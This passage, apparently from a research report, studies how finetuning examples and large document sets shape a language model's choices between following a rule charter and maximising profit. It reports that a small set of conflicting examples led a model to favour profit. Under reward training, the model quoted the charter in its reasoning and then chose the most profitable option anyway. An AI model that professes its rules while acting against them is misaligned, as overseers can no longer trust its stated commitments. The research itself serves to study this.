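| Profit | 92% | 46% |

A few tens of thousands of tokens affected behaviour more than 190 million did. Expanding the documents, to as many as a billion tokens, generally changed behaviour less than changing the finetuning examples did.

The effect of the 2% is less strange given that the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and so gave the model no reason to prefer one. The 164 examples that did distinguish the motives all favoured the same one. They also came last and had the same format as the test. As with the rare trigger, the share that matters is the share of text relevant to the particular choice, and here the lack of competing text explains the result much better than the count does.

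The kind of text mattered even without a conflict. When the finetuning examples covered only five of the charter's rules, the largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, compared with 19% if it hadn't. Some of those documents showed models applying the two rules. Replacing them with the same number of tokens of description reduced the gain, so describing a rule was less effective than also showing it in use. Baines and colleagues didn't compare varied documents with copies, and their documents spanned many types and audiences.

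The conflicting examples changed the models' choices without erasing the effects of their earlier training. The model that mostly chose profit still recited the charter and stated a preference for following rules about as often as before. In another experiment, the team trained the model by trial and error with rewards instead of worked examples, on cases where both motives earned the same reward. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and used it to narrow the options, but then chose the most profitable ship.
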